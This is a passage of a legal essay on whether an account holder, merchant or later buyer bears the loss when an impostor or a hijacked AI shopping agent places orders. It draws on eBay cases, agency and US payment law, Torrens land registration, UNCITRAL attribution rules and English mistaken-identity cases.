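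eBay's terms said that members were liable for all activity on their accounts. The court found that these terms applied only between each member and eBay. If they did give every bidder a claim, they would be invalid, because they would make members pay for misuse they neither knew about nor could have prevented. In a later dispute over a misused account, which reached the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht in Bremen, a regional appeal court, the lower court also rejected the claim. It considered a mere suspicion of careless password-keeping insufficient.

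The 2011 judgment strongly supports Ana, with two reservations. First, the bidder had lost only a bargain, while Ben has lost €4,000 worth of stock, although nothing in the court's reasoning depended on that difference. Second, the court held that a bidder could not safely conclude that the person using an account was its owner, because login details were easy to steal at the time. A fingerprint check on every order would be better evidence than a password, so a future court might decide differently, but under AP2 that check never reaches the merchant.

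Some German scholars think the court protected account holders too much. Usui's (臼井) *インターネット取引における“同一性外観責任”論の展開*, a Japanese survey of the debate, describes several proposals to make account holders liable because their accounts create an appearance of identity. One of the scholars, Borges, starts from the fact that an account belongs to a particular person and nobody else may use it, so a counterparty means to contract with the account holder. The court largely agreed with that, but not that this link between account and person is enough to make the holder liable.

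### When the impostor commands the owner's own agent

Ana's position is weakest when she has deployed a real AI agent and the impostor controls it with a false message or planted text. Ben can then point out that she chose the agent, connected it to her card and let it shop. If it has already bought from him twenty times and she paid each time, he can also point to repeated conduct, which was missing in the eBay case.

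If a forged email from "the boss" tricks a firm's purchasing clerk into ordering from a regular supplier, the firm will normally have to pay, because it gave the clerk the job and the supplier couldn't see the email. Ben can make the same argument about Ana's agent. US law also helps him. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) calls it well settled that software can form contracts on behalf of its users under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most states have adopted. A comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so the user bears the consequences of a malfunction.

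Ben could even argue that the agent had actual authority. Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act. If Ana told her agent to buy whatever she asks for in a particular chat, and the impostor writes there from her account, a human assistant could reasonably believe that the request was hers. However, Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that the Restatement also expects agents to interpret instructions sensibly and sometimes to ask for clarification. An assistant should query a sudden order for €4,000 worth of cameras to be sent to a new address.

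Ana's best reply is that she presented the agent as acting for her but made no representation about the impostor. If software is an instrument, whether she is bound depends on who was using it. If a stranger orders a pizza on Ana's phone, she is not the customer, even though she bought the phone and pays its bill. On this argument, a hijacked agent is more like the phone than the clerk.

The clerk comparison also leaves out the clerk's own liability. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a human agent who spends $150 when the limit was $100 and has to pay the extra $50. Software has no money and cannot be sued. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the company providing the service, which would have to take full responsibility for what its software does. Ben could then sue that company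 rather than Ana, perhaps for breaking the promise that an agent has the authority it claims. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a different view from the law professor Christina Lee, who calls the developers of AI agents "shadow principals". She argues that they influence what agents do but fit none of the existing categories of agency law.

Writers who want to hold deployers to what their software says mostly have businesses in mind. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that a company should honour its chatbot's promises because it chose the chatbot, controls it and can monitor it. She cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares, though it relied on negligent misrepresentation, not apparent authority. Ana chose her agent too,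 but she didn't build it and can't inspect how it decides whose instructions to follow. A company that runs its own purchasing agent is much closer to Air Canada's position.

The most important fact is probably what Ana told merchants before the fraud. She may have signed the open mandate for one camera under €1,500. If planted text then makes her agent order such a camera from Ben, his belief that the agent has her authority rests on a statement she signed for merchants to rely on. It is hard to see why that statement shouldn't count as a representation, so the claim that the owner is never bound seems wrong here. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cautions that current technical protocols cannot establish whether anyone validly granted an agent's legal authority. That is a good objection to binding Ana if a thief signed the mandate, but a weak one if she signed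 it herself.

Without a mandate, Ben has only the agent's request and the provider's assurance. Ana's use of an agent tells him little about whether she wants four thousand euros' worth of cameras, and I expect the argument from apparent authority to fail unless she had a history of similar purchases.

### What US payment law adds

If Ana were a US consumer, federal law would limit her loss on the payment even if she were found to be bound by the contract. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from a trade group for US retail banks, sets out the two main regulations. Regulation Z covers credit cards and limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts, and under it a customer whose card or login is lost or stolen loses at most $50 if they report it within two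 business days of finding out, and at most $500 if they report it later. If a fraudulent transfer appears on a bank statement and the customer does not report it within 60 days, there is no limit on what they can lose through later transfers. The card networks promise customers more protection than these regulations do.

Neither regulation decides whether Ana owes Ben the price. But once the bank has refunded her, the card networks' rules may let the bank pass the loss to Ben through a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the merchant bears the loss unless it can produce enough evidence that the payment was properly authorised.

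Both regulations have an exception for people the customer trusted. Regulation E's exception covers anyone the customer gave the card or login to, until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. It does not cover someone who got them by tricking the customer. Regulation Z's exception covers anyone with actual, implied or apparent authority, so the common-law test applies. The Consumer Bankers Association asks what happens when an AI agent with access to an account is compromised, but does not answer.

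The answer under Regulation E depends on who initiated the transfer. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the software cannot be the person Ana trusted with access. That leaves the provider and the impostor. Ana gave the provider access, so a bank could argue that the provider made the payment through its agent, like a friend who uses her card after falling for a scam. But nobody at the provider decided to buy anything. The impostor chose the cameras, the shop and the delivery address, and Ana gave the impostor no access. The better reading is that the impostor initiated the transfer and the exception does not apply, though the bank's argument is respectable.

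Under Regulation Z a bank might also argue that Ana benefited from her agent. In a 2001 Connecticut case, a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user of his account. The court held that he could not call the disputed charges unauthorised, even though a different person may have made them. The general convenience of having an agent is a much weaker benefit, because the test is whether Ana benefited from the disputed charge.

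### Would owners leave their accounts unguarded?

One objection is that people who never pay for fraud have little reason to prevent it. Ana could reuse one password everywhere, let her agent obey anyone who uses her name, and set no spending limit, while Ben paid for the resulting losses. The eBay judgment partly allows this, since the careless account holder in that case owed the bidder nothing.

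US law has accepted that risk for decades. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer's negligence, such as writing the PIN on the card, cannot increase their liability beyond the caps. The Consumer Bankers Association, whose members pay for many of these refunds, credits the rules with giving consumers the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. The only carelessness the caps penalise is failing to report a fraud. This is sensible because checking a bank statement takes a few minutes, whereas most customers cannot protect an AI agent from planted text.

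Ana also has her own reasons to be careful. An impostor in her account can read her messages, lock her out and spend money that may take her weeks to recover.

The reply is weaker for businesses. Regulation E doesn't protect a company's bank account, and a company can set spending limits, restrict who may instruct its purchasing agent and review its orders every day. If it does none of this and a supplier ships goods on a forged instruction, the supplier has a much better case under section 2.05 that the company carelessly caused the mistake.

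## The view that a deal that passed the checks should stand

A supplier like Ben, who ships goods on a forged instruction, usually knows nothing about how the buyer guards its passwords or supervises its software. He sees an order, a signature and the result of a check. On this view, he does not have to investigate further. If he properly ran the check that the law or the parties had chosen, and the order passed, the deal stands even though Ana never permitted it.

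The argument is that people who trade at a distance need a point at which they can stop checking. Ben will never meet Ana. If he can still bear the loss after an order passes the checks, he has to investigate further, and there is little more he can find out. He could telephone her, but the number on the order may be the impostor's. He could hold the goods for a month or refuse orders from software. These precautions mean delays and higher prices for honest customers, including Ana when no one is impersonating her.

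Resales make the problem worse. Suppose Ben buys the domain name for €30,000, builds a shop on it, and sells the business to Cleo two years later. If the forgery undoes his purchase, it undoes hers too. She couldn't have discovered the forgery by questioning Ben, because he didn't know about it either.

### The Torrens system

Buyers of land used to face this problem at every sale. A seller proved ownership with a bundle of old deeds, and under the nemo dat rule one forgery in the chain could leave the buyer with nothing. The buyer's lawyer therefore read back through the deeds, and at the next sale another lawyer repeated the work.

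In 1858 South Australia replaced this with a register proposed by Robert Torrens. In a lecture on the system's history, Croucher (2008) reports that Torrens ended the speech introducing his bill with "Carthage must be destroyed!" She takes Carthage to mean anything that stood in the way of quick and reliable land transfers.

In a Torrens system the seller still signs a transfer, but the buyer becomes the owner only when a public registrar enters the buyer's name. Sir Garfield Barwick, an Australian chief justice, called this "title by registration". Skead and Carruthers use the phrase in *Fraud against the Registrar* to explain why a defect in the transfer doesn't invalidate the title. The registered owner holds the land free of other people's claims, apart from a few exceptions that the statute lists.

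One exception is fraud, which the courts have defined narrowly. Skead and Carruthers quote the Privy Council's 1905 decision in *Assets Co v Mere Roihi*, which requires actual dishonesty by the registered owner or the owner's agent. Someone is not dishonest merely for missing a forgery that more care would have uncovered, but may be if they grew suspicious and avoided asking "for fear of learning the truth". Under the same rule, a merchant would not have to look for fraud, but could not ignore a fraud he suspected.

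### A forged mortgage and a blank transfer

The leading case on forged documents is the Privy Council's *Frazer v Walker* (1967), an appeal from New Zealand. Alan Frazer and his wife Flora were the registered owners of a farm in a suburb of Auckland. In 1961 Mrs Frazer arranged to borrow £3,000 from a couple named Radomski, with the farm as security. She signed the mortgage and forged her husband's signature. A clerk at her solicitors' office witnessed both signatures, although the forged one was already on the document.

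The Radomskis' solicitors registered the mortgage. When Mrs Frazer defaulted, the Radomskis sold the farm at auction to Douglas Walker, who became the registered owner in November 1962. Neither he nor the Radomskis knew about the forgery. According to France-Hudson's *Mr Frazer versus Mr Walker*, Mr Frazer first learned that something was wrong when a bailiff arrived with a warrant for possession.

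Mr Frazer asked the courts to cancel the entries and lost at every level. New Zealand's Court of Appeal relied only on Mr Walker's position as an innocent purchaser. The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, went further and held that the Radomskis' title had been safe from the moment of registration, although they had taken the forged document themselves. This rule is called immediate indefeasibility. Deferred indefeasibility would have protected Mr Walker but not the Radomskis.

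The loss was not entirely one-sided, because part of the £3,000 paid off the £1,732 owing on an earlier mortgage on the farm. The Privy Council also allowed for personal claims against a registered owner. If Mr Walker had promised Mr Frazer something, for example, registration would not have released him from the promise.

Four years later the High Court of Australia followed this decision in *Breskvar v Wall*. The Breskvars owned land in Queensland and signed a transfer as security for a loan, leaving the buyer's name blank. The lender wrote in the name of his grandson, Wall, who became the registered owner. A Queensland stamp duty statute made the blank transfer void, but the court held that registration had still passed ownership to Wall.

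Wall was implicated in the fraud, so the Breskvars could have recovered the land from him, but he first agreed to sell it to an innocent company. Although the company had not yet registered its purchase, it won, partly because the Breskvars had handed over a document that made the fraud possible. Mr Frazer lost even though he had done nothing comparable.

### Why judges and scholars defend the rule

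The Privy Council considered immunity from other claims central to registration, because if buyers had to worry about whether the document behind an entry was valid, they would be reading old deeds again.

Australia's High Court has taken the same approach to disputes that involve no forgery. QLS Proctor (2021), a magazine for Queensland solicitors, reports a case about building restrictions on a plot in Fulham, South Australia. A judge in the state's appeal court thought the plot's title would have prompted a prudent conveyancer to search for other plots under the same scheme. The High Court unanimously found for the buyers, who had not searched beyond their own title.

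France-Hudson describes *Frazer v Walker* as a choice of "transactional certainty" over "individual justice", and thinks the choice was right. He argues that when the rule is clear, lawyers can tell their clients who would win, and people settle. He also cites the law scholar Elizabeth Toomey, who argues that lenders need the same protection as buyers. If a forgery the lender knew nothing about could defeat a registered mortgage, every mortgage would be worth less as security.

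New Zealand has since given up some of that certainty. Its Land Transfer Act 2017 keeps immediate indefeasibility but lets a court restore the previous owner where leaving the new one on the register would be "manifestly unjust". Forgery alone doesn't meet that standard. The court cannot make the order if compensation would properly deal with the injustice, or if the new owner has already transferred the land to someone acting in good faith. The previous owner must apply within six months of when they learned, or should have learned, of the change.

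The reformers had people like Mr Frazer in mind, yet France-Hudson concludes that he would probably still lose. The Radomskis acted honestly, and Mr Walker took the farm through a genuine sale under a mortgage that was valid at the time. But Mr Walker would now have to argue four points to keep his farm, and could lose a lot of money even if he won.

This is a lawyer's reading of a recent statute. When France-Hudson wrote, courts had used the new power to correct the register only once, to undo a registrar's mistake that nobody wanted to defend. He also concedes that nobody knows how many disputes the old rule had kept out of court. The claim that finality makes trade cheaper therefore rests on a plausible account of how buyers and their lawyers behave, without measurements to support it.

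The reasoning also fits Mr Walker better than the Radomskis. He relied on a register that listed their mortgage. They consulted a register that correctly listed Mr Frazer as an owner, and were deceived by a signature. Ben is in the Radomskis' position, because the domain register in case 2 correctly shows that Ana owns the name and his mistake is about who is selling it.

### "Indefeasibility for what?"

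Registration protects less than it first appears to. Suppose a forger mortgages Ana's house and the registrar enters the mortgage. The lender holds a valid mortgage, but it only secures a debt, and Ana never borrowed anything. Australian courts ask what the protected entry entitles its holder to, or "indefeasibility for what?"

Carter Newell's *Ippin Textiles* (2021), an Australian law firm's note on a New South Wales appeal, describes an impersonation that began in 2018, when a fraudster got the companies regulator to record him as the only director of a company that owned three parcels of land. He opened a bank account in the company's name, persuaded the land registry to issue him replacement certificates of title, then borrowed $4 million against the land and disappeared with the money. The lenders sold the land and claimed the proceeds.

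They lost in the Court of Appeal. The court accepted that the registered mortgages were indefeasible, but the mortgages secured money advanced to the company, and the company had received none, so the proceeds belonged to the company. The court held that paying the money into an account in the company's name made no difference, because the fraudster controlled the account and stole what arrived.

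The Supreme Court of New Zealand reached a similar result in *Westpac New Zealand Ltd v Alan John Clark* (2009). The NZ Herald reports that an impostor with a false passport obtained a $180,400 mortgage loan on a woman's house in Auckland. The bank's solicitor was slow to register the mortgage, and by the time he tried, the registrar had blocked further entries on the title. The bank sued him for the loss. The court found that his delay had caused the bank no loss, because the loan terms were in a separate contract that was also forged, so even a registered mortgage would have secured nothing.

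The result depends on how the lender drafted the mortgage:

- A traditional mortgage states the sum on its face. Registration protects that sum, and the lender can take it from the sale of the land.
- An "all monies" mortgage secures whatever the owner owes under other agreements. If those agreements are forged, the owner owes nothing and the mortgage secures nothing.

Courts have sometimes disagreed about which documents protect the lender. *Forged mortgage and loan documents*, a post on the barristers' blog CommBar Matters, describes a 2009 decision in Victoria, Australia, that favoured the lender because the mortgage and the loan agreement defined the borrower in the same way. In 2015 another Victorian judge followed the New South Wales cases and found for the owner. The law firm Maddocks notes that the later decision leaves lenders protected where the mortgage itself contains the promise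 to pay.

It is odd that an innocent owner could lose their house because of where a lender's lawyer put a clause. During the Supreme Court of New Zealand's hearing of the Westpac appeal, Chief Justice Elias asked counsel whether the accepted treatment of fixed-sum mortgages might have to change.

Similarly, a closed payment mandate resembles a traditional mortgage, while an open one resembles an "all monies" mortgage because any debt comes from a later order. If a legislature made recorded mandates final and courts read them as they read mortgages, a forged closed mandate for €4,000 could stand, while a forged open mandate for "anything under €5,000" would entitle Ben to nothing, even though Ana consented to neither. Merchants would soon insist on closed mandates.

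A more important limit for Ben is that registration settles only who has rights in a particular piece of land. The forger's victim can lose the land, or part of its value, but none of these decisions made an innocent owner personally liable for the forger's loan. In case 1 Ben is claiming €4,000 from Ana, not an asset on a register, and the Torrens cases don't support that claim. They help him much more in case 2, where he has paid for a domain name and a register lists him as its holder.

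### Article 13 and electronic messages

The nearest thing to a Torrens rule for messages comes from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model commercial laws. Article 13 of UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Electronic Commerce* (1996) lays down when the recipient of a message may treat it as coming from its apparent sender. If Ana is the apparent sender and Ben the recipient, he may do so in any of these situations:

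1. Ana sent the message, or somebody with her authority did.
2. It came from an information system that Ana, or somebody on her behalf, had programmed to operate automatically.
3. Ben properly applied a checking procedure to which Ana had previously agreed.
4. The sender was a person whose relationship with Ana, or with an agent of hers, gave them access to the method she uses to identify her messages.

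The third rule follows this view most closely. It can bind Ana to a stranger's message because she accepted the check and the message passed it. According to the guide that UNCITRAL published with the law, it can be enough that she and Ben agreed on the check through a third-party service provider, so Ana's contract with her agent provider might count. The guide adds that the rule doesn't apply in an open environment where the parties have no prior agreement.

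The fourth rule covers impostors who gain access through their relationship with the owner, such as an employee who knows the firm's password or a relative who borrows a phone. It would probably have changed the reasoning in the German eBay case, because the fiancé got access to the account through his relationship with its holder. The bidder might still have lost, because a recipient cannot use this rule if reasonable care would have exposed the impostor, and the listing gave the fiancé's email address and mobile number.

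The guide explains the fourth rule and its exception together as a way of putting the loss on the side whose negligence let the message through. That works badly if Ana's "agent" includes the company that runs her software. A dishonest engineer there who uses the company's signing key has gained access through a relationship with somebody acting for Ana, so Ana would bear a loss caused by someone she couldn't have vetted or supervised.

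Ana can stop Ben from relying on the third and fourth rules by telling him that the message isn't hers. Once he has had reasonable time to react, he can no longer treat it as hers. If she emails him on Tuesday and he ships on Thursday, he bears the loss.

National legislatures were free to leave all this out. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, points out that a model law is not a treaty, and that countries may adopt parts of it and alter the rest. Chong and Chao (2006) record that Singapore was the first to implement it, in 1998. Two other countries took a different line on attribution:

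- In the United States, section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. A security procedure that worked well is evidence of this, but it doesn't bind somebody who did nothing.
- In Australia, section 15 of the Electronic Transactions Act 1999 binds the apparent sender, for the purposes of federal law, only if they sent the message or authorised it. The parties can agree otherwise, and the ordinary rules on apparent authority still apply.

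Australia, which invented Torrens registration, lets a forged transfer of land stand but refused to apply the same principle to a forged email.

UNCITRAL has also moved away from Article 13. Its 2001 model law on electronic signatures requires the holder of a signing key to take reasonable care of it, and the 2005 UN convention on electronic contracting has no attribution rule. In 2024 the commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN Information Service (2024) describes as covering contracts made with artificial intelligence. Under Article 7 of that law, an automated system's action is attributed according to the procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution. The 2024 law omits Article 13's rule about the owner's circle.

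The two texts would treat the frauds against Ana differently:

| How the order came about | Article 13 (1996) | Article 7 (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger copies Ana's signing key | Hers if she had agreed to the check that Ben ran | The thief's, unless an agreed procedure makes it hers |
| A flatmate uses Ana's account | Hers, unless Ben should have noticed | The flatmate's, unless an agreed procedure makes it hers |
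| A provider accepts an impostor as Ana and issues an agent | Not hers | Not hers |
| A false message deceives Ana's own agent | Probably hers, because her automatic system sent the order | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because Article 7 doesn't define who "uses" an agent that takes orders from the wrong person. Ana is the user in the ordinary sense because she switched it on and gave it the job of shopping, but the impostor used it to buy these cameras. The words "for that purpose" favour Ana, but a court could read them either way. Article 7 also refers to "the parties to a contract", and after an impersonation the dispute is often about whether Ana is a party.

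The law on this may change again. UNCITRAL (2026) is merging its electronic commerce texts, including the 1996 law, so its drafters have to decide what to do with Article 13.

Meanwhile, private terms may fill the gap. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a joint project with UNCITRAL, is meant to give firms and online marketplaces wording for their own rules. Two companies that trade every week can sensibly agree that an order with a valid signature is binding, since each benefits from the rule when selling and bears its risk when buying. If the same clause appeared in terms Ana never read, the German eBay judgment suggests that a court might not enforce it against her.

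### What would carry over to a register of agents or mandates

A register could list which AI agents act for whom, or which mandates are in force. Ben could then look up the agent that placed the order, find it listed as Ana's, and ship. A Torrens rule would make the entry final even if an impostor had obtained it. Whether that would be fair depends on features that land registers have and today's payment protocols lack.

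A public registrar for land can refuse or block an entry. In the Westpac case, the registrar's block on the title kept the forged mortgage off the register. Registrars can be fooled, as the replacement certificates in the *Ippin Textiles* case show, but people can complain to an official and a court can order a correction. Google's AP2 has no equivalent, and the provider whose signature a merchant may have to trust is a private company that earns money by enrolling customers.

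Land also has one record per parcel, so Ana can see every mortgage on her house in one place. She cannot look up every agent that claims to act for her, because an impostor may have enrolled as Ana with a provider she has never used. Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, write that every major cloud platform has released its own identity system for agents and that these systems share no common standard. Fisher runs a company that sells technology for recording agreements, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but the description matches what AP2 leaves open.

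Fisher and McCormack describe one attempt by developers to build a common list. ERC-8004, a standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, sets up registries for agents' identities, track records and tested abilities. No central authority runs these registries, which makes them hard to tamper with but also means that no official can remove a forged entry.

Domain names are more like land in this respect, because each name has a single authoritative entry and Ana can see at once if it has changed. A finality rule for domain names would therefore be a smaller step than one for agents or mandates, though private bodies keep the record.

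The missing feature that affects Ana most is compensation. New Zealand pays owners who lose land through the register, and if a court uses its new power to take land back from an innocent buyer, the buyer can claim instead. Finality is easier to defend when the person it harms is compensated. AP2 has no such fund, and under the card networks' chargeback rules a payment can be reversed weeks after the merchant has shipped. A merchant who wants finality is asking for card customers to lose that protection.

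A forged agent entry could also do more damage than a forged mortgage, which burdens one property once. If the register listed an impostor's software as Ana's agent, the software could keep buying, from any merchant who checked the register, until she noticed. Any rule that made such entries final would need to cap total purchases and give Ana a quick way to cancel the entry.

In land law, it can also matter who collects the owner's consent. In a New Zealand case that reached the Supreme Court in 2008, a finance company called Dollars & Sense left it to the borrower, Rodney Nathan, to get his parents' signatures on a mortgage. He forged his mother's. She argued that he had been acting as the lender's agent, which made his fraud the lender's own, and the lender lost. On the same reasoning, a merchant who chooses the company that collects Ana's approval should not be able to rely on a finality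 rule if somebody at that company forges it.

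## The view that whoever dealt with the impostor bears the loss

A finality rule would protect Ben even when he dealt with the impostor himself. A middle rule would protect only later buyers, who took no part in that deal and would keep what they bought. Under the middle rule, Ben would bear the loss because he had the chance to find out who was really on the other side.

Under this rule Ben can't collect €4,000 from Ana in case 1 and has to return the domain name in case 2. In case 3 Cleo keeps the cameras. But if Ben sells the domain name to Cleo before anybody notices the forgery, Cleo keeps it, and Ana has to pursue the impostor or, where the law allows it, claim the money Cleo paid Ben.

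English judges have applied a version of this rule to some sales of goods to impostors and refused to apply it to others. Ontario and Malaysia apply a version of it to land.

### Five sellers and what they checked

The English cases differ mainly in what convinced the seller. McKendrick, in *Contract Law*, reprints the judgments in the four that came before *Shogun*.

| Case | How the impostor convinced the seller | Who lost |
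| --- | --- | --- |
| *Cundy v Lindsay* (1878) | He signed his letters to look like those of a respected firm in the same street | The later buyer |
| *Phillips v Brooks* (1919) | He gave Sir George Bullough's name and address, which the jeweller found in a directory | The seller |
| *Ingram v Little* (1961) | He gave the name and address of a Mr Hutchinson, which one of two sisters selling their car found in a telephone directory | The later buyer |
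| *Lewis v Averay* (1972) | He showed a student selling his car a film-studio pass with his own photograph and an actor's name | The seller |
| *Shogun Finance v Hudson* (2003) | He produced Mr Patel's driving licence and copied the signature, and Mr Patel had good credit | The later buyer |

The middle rule fits only *Phillips* and *Lewis*, where the courts held the contract voidable. In the other three they held it void.

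The checks didn't show that the buyer was the person he claimed to be. A telephone directory can show that a Mr Hutchinson lives at Stanstead House, but not that the man in the drawing room is Mr Hutchinson or that his cheque will clear, as Lord Justice Devlin pointed out in his dissent in *Ingram*. A valid signature on an AP2 mandate has much the same weakness.

The three sellers who met their buyer would have been saved by a simpler precaution, keeping the goods until the money arrived. The sisters at first refused to take any cheque, and Mr Lewis wanted to wait until his cleared. The false Sir George even told the jeweller to clear the cheque first, then asked to take the ring straight away because the next day was his wife's birthday. Each seller handed over the goods before being paid. This supports making the seller bear the loss, since he could have protected himself without knowing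 who the buyer was. Lord Denning reasoned similarly in *Lewis*: the seller made the fraud possible by letting the rogue have the car, while the later buyer, Mr Averay, knew nothing of their dealings. Ben can't easily take the same precaution, because a chargeback can reverse a card payment weeks after he ships.

The later buyer usually dealt with the impostor too. Blenkarn, the crook in *Cundy*, himself resold the handkerchiefs. The man who had agreed to pay Mr Lewis £450 for his car sold it to Mr Averay for £200, posing as Mr Lewis. In *Ingram*, Lord Justice Pearce thought the later buyers had been no wiser or more careful than the sisters. Cleo, who is offered €4,000 worth of cameras for €2,500, could at least ask for a receipt, so Ben was not the only one with a chance to check. She could ask whether her seller owned the cameras, but she had no way to investigate how he had persuaded Ben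 to part with them.

### Face-to-face and written deals

English judges presume that a seller who deals with somebody in person means to contract with that person, whatever name he gives. Lord Justice Pearce gave an example at each extreme. A shopkeeper who sells for cash to a man pretending to be famous has sold to that man, because the shopkeeper would have sold to anyone. Somebody who commissions a portrait from an unknown artist posing as a famous painter has made an offer only to the famous painter. Pearce placed the sisters' sale near the middle, and thought it moved closer to the portrait example once the talk turned from cash to a cheque.

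In *Shogun*, the House of Lords rejected the result in *Ingram*. Chandler and Devenney conclude in *Mistake as to Identity and the Threads of Objectivity* that the presumption for face-to-face deals is now close to irrebuttable. The Lords were divided on deals made in writing.

The impostor in *Shogun* had stood in a showroom, but the finance company never saw him. It worked from faxed copies of the licence and the agreement. Kwiatkowski reports that the Court of Appeal treated the dealer as a mere conduit for information, which made the face-to-face presumption irrelevant. In the Lords, the three judges in the majority took different routes to the same answer:

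- Lord Hobhouse held that the written agreement named Mr Patel and that evidence from outside the document could not put somebody else in his place.
- Lord Phillips held that a written description which unequivocally identifies one individual settles who the party is.
- Lord Walker looked at what the company had done, and concluded that it had plainly meant to accept an offer from the real Mr Patel.

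All three routes left Mr Hudson without title to a car for which he had paid £17,000.

In the House of Lords, Lords Nicholls and Millett would have let him keep the car, because the company had agreed to hire it to the customer in the showroom. The fraud led the company to agree and entitled it to cancel, but there was still an agreement. Lord Nicholls gave the example of a buyer who is tricked into paying for the shirt Bobby Moore supposedly wore in the 1966 World Cup final. The buyer wanted only the shirt Moore wore, but the law treats him as having bought the shirt in front of him, with a right to cancel. Lord Millett asked why a letter should be any different from a conversation, since a seller who writes back to "Mr Patel" is answering whoever wrote to him. Both judges wanted to overrule *Cundy*.

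Lord Phillips said he was "strongly attracted" to this argument but decided against it. Lord Walker doubted its moral premise, that the later buyer is always the more innocent party. The trial judge had thought that Mr Hudson acted carelessly.

The dissent is more persuasive where Cleo is concerned, because whether the impostor lied to Ben in person or by letter makes no difference to how she behaved or what she could have known. The majority's approach gives more certainty to the parties to a written contract, who can rely on the names in it, but Cleo has never seen that contract.

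### The 1966 proposal and the American rule

Parliament could have settled this long before *Shogun* by adopting a 1966 recommendation from the Law Reform Committee, a group of judges and lawyers who advised the British government. The Committee recommended treating a contract made under a mistake about the buyer's identity as voidable where a later buyer's rights were at stake. Under that rule, the seller in *Cundy* would have lost. The seller could still have cancelled the contract with the crook, but could not have recovered the goods from somebody who had already bought them honestly.

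The committee also considered when a defrauded seller's cancellation of the sale should defeat a later buyer's claim. In *Car and Universal Finance v Caldwell*, decided in the 1960s, a man who had sold his Jaguar for a worthless cheque told the police and the Automobile Association as soon as the cheque bounced. The Court of Appeal held that he had cancelled the sale, although the crook had vanished and knew nothing about it. The committee thought that cancellation should count against later buyers only once the seller had told the crook. A prompt fraud report from Ben might therefore defeat Cleo's claim under *Caldwell*, but not under the committee's proposal, because Ben cannot reach the impostor.

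Parliament enacted neither recommendation. In *Shogun*, Lord Justice Brooke said the law was in a "sorry condition" that only Parliament or the House of Lords could remedy.

Section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which would let Cleo keep the cameras in New York, is in force in nearly every US state and goes further than the committee proposed. It also protects her if the crook paid the seller with a cheque that later bounced, or got the goods through a fraud that counts as larceny, whether the crook and the seller dealt by letter or in person. The later buyers in *Cundy* and *Ingram* would have won under this section. *Mistaken Identity, Contract Formation and Cutting the Gordian Knot*, a case note on *Shogun*, contrasts English law with this section and with section 932 of the German Civil Code, which also protects good-faith buyers.

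The American section has a gap that matters for AI agents. In the nineteenth century, a Massachusetts court ruled that a man who buys goods in person under a merchant's name gets title to them, but a man who claims to be the merchant's brother, buying on the merchant's behalf, does not, because the seller never meant to sell to the man in front of him. Section 2-403 protects people who buy from a "purchaser", and a false go-between has never claimed to be buying for himself. A court could read the word broadly enough to include him, but Ben's lawyer would argue that it shouldn't.

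### Which side of the English line an AI agent's order falls on

Lord Nicholls asked whether the answer should differ between meetings, letters, telephone calls and emails, but he was not considering software buyers. An order that an AI agent sends as a signed message most resembles a letter. On Chandler and Devenney's reading, Lord Walker treated email as writing and was willing to consider extending the face-to-face presumption to the telephone but no further.

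On that approach, the name on the order probably decides who bears the loss. If the order names Ana and carries a credential issued to her, it describes one identifiable person. A court that follows Lord Phillips would find that Ben meant to deal with Ana, that Ana never agreed, and that the cameras still belong to Ben. Cleo would have to return them. Delivery to the impostor's address wouldn't necessarily help her, since Lindsay sent the handkerchiefs to the crook's room at 37 Wood Street although the real Blenkiron firm traded at number 123, and Cundy still lost.

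Cleo can reply that the name only identified a funded account. Ben would have sent the cameras to anybody whose card worked, like Pearce's shopkeeper selling for cash. In *Shogun* the name mattered much more, because the finance company used it to find Mr Patel's credit history and lent on the strength of that history. For this reason Lord Hobhouse called the customer's identity fundamental to a consumer credit transaction.

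How good this reply is depends on how Ben gets paid:

- If Ben sends Ana an invoice payable in thirty days, he is trusting her in particular. The name is close to being all he has, and Cleo's argument fails.
- If the money is irrevocably his before he ships, the name hardly matters, and the deal looks like a cash sale to whoever sent the order.
- A card payment falls between the two. Ben has an authorisation from the card network, but it depends on the card being used by its real holder, and the payment can be reversed if it wasn't.

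Even for the cash-like sale, the majority's reasoning in *Shogun* is an obstacle for Cleo, because it considered how the seller had identified the other party and not why that identity mattered to the seller. An English court would probably still go by the name on a card order. That result is hard to defend, since Ben would keep his claim to the cameras because of a name he had barely looked at.

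An AI agent also presents itself as acting for somebody. Lord Justice Devlin wanted a strong presumption in favour of the person present, but he accepted one clear exception, for a person who poses only as an agent. The seller then has no thought of contracting with him, and if he has no authority there is no contract. On this reasoning, the deal with Ana's supposed agent is void even if a court treats a live exchange with software as face to face. Cleo answers that software is legally a tool, not an agent, so the order came from whoever was using it, under a false name. Both views are arguable, and neither depends on whether Ben or Cleo deserves the cameras more.

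The form of the exchange could matter just as much. A voice agent that telephones Ben's shop might benefit from the extension that Lord Walker had in mind, while the same agent placing the same order through a checkout page would not. Lord Millett asked whether a "disembodied voice" should count as physical presence. If Ben's shop is automated too, nobody on either side forms any belief about who the buyer is. Lord Cairns decided *Cundy* by asking whose name had been in the sellers' minds, and that question has no answer when a checkout server takes the order. The Lords in *Shogun* instead asked what the words and conduct would mean to a reasonable observer, and that test can be applied to software.

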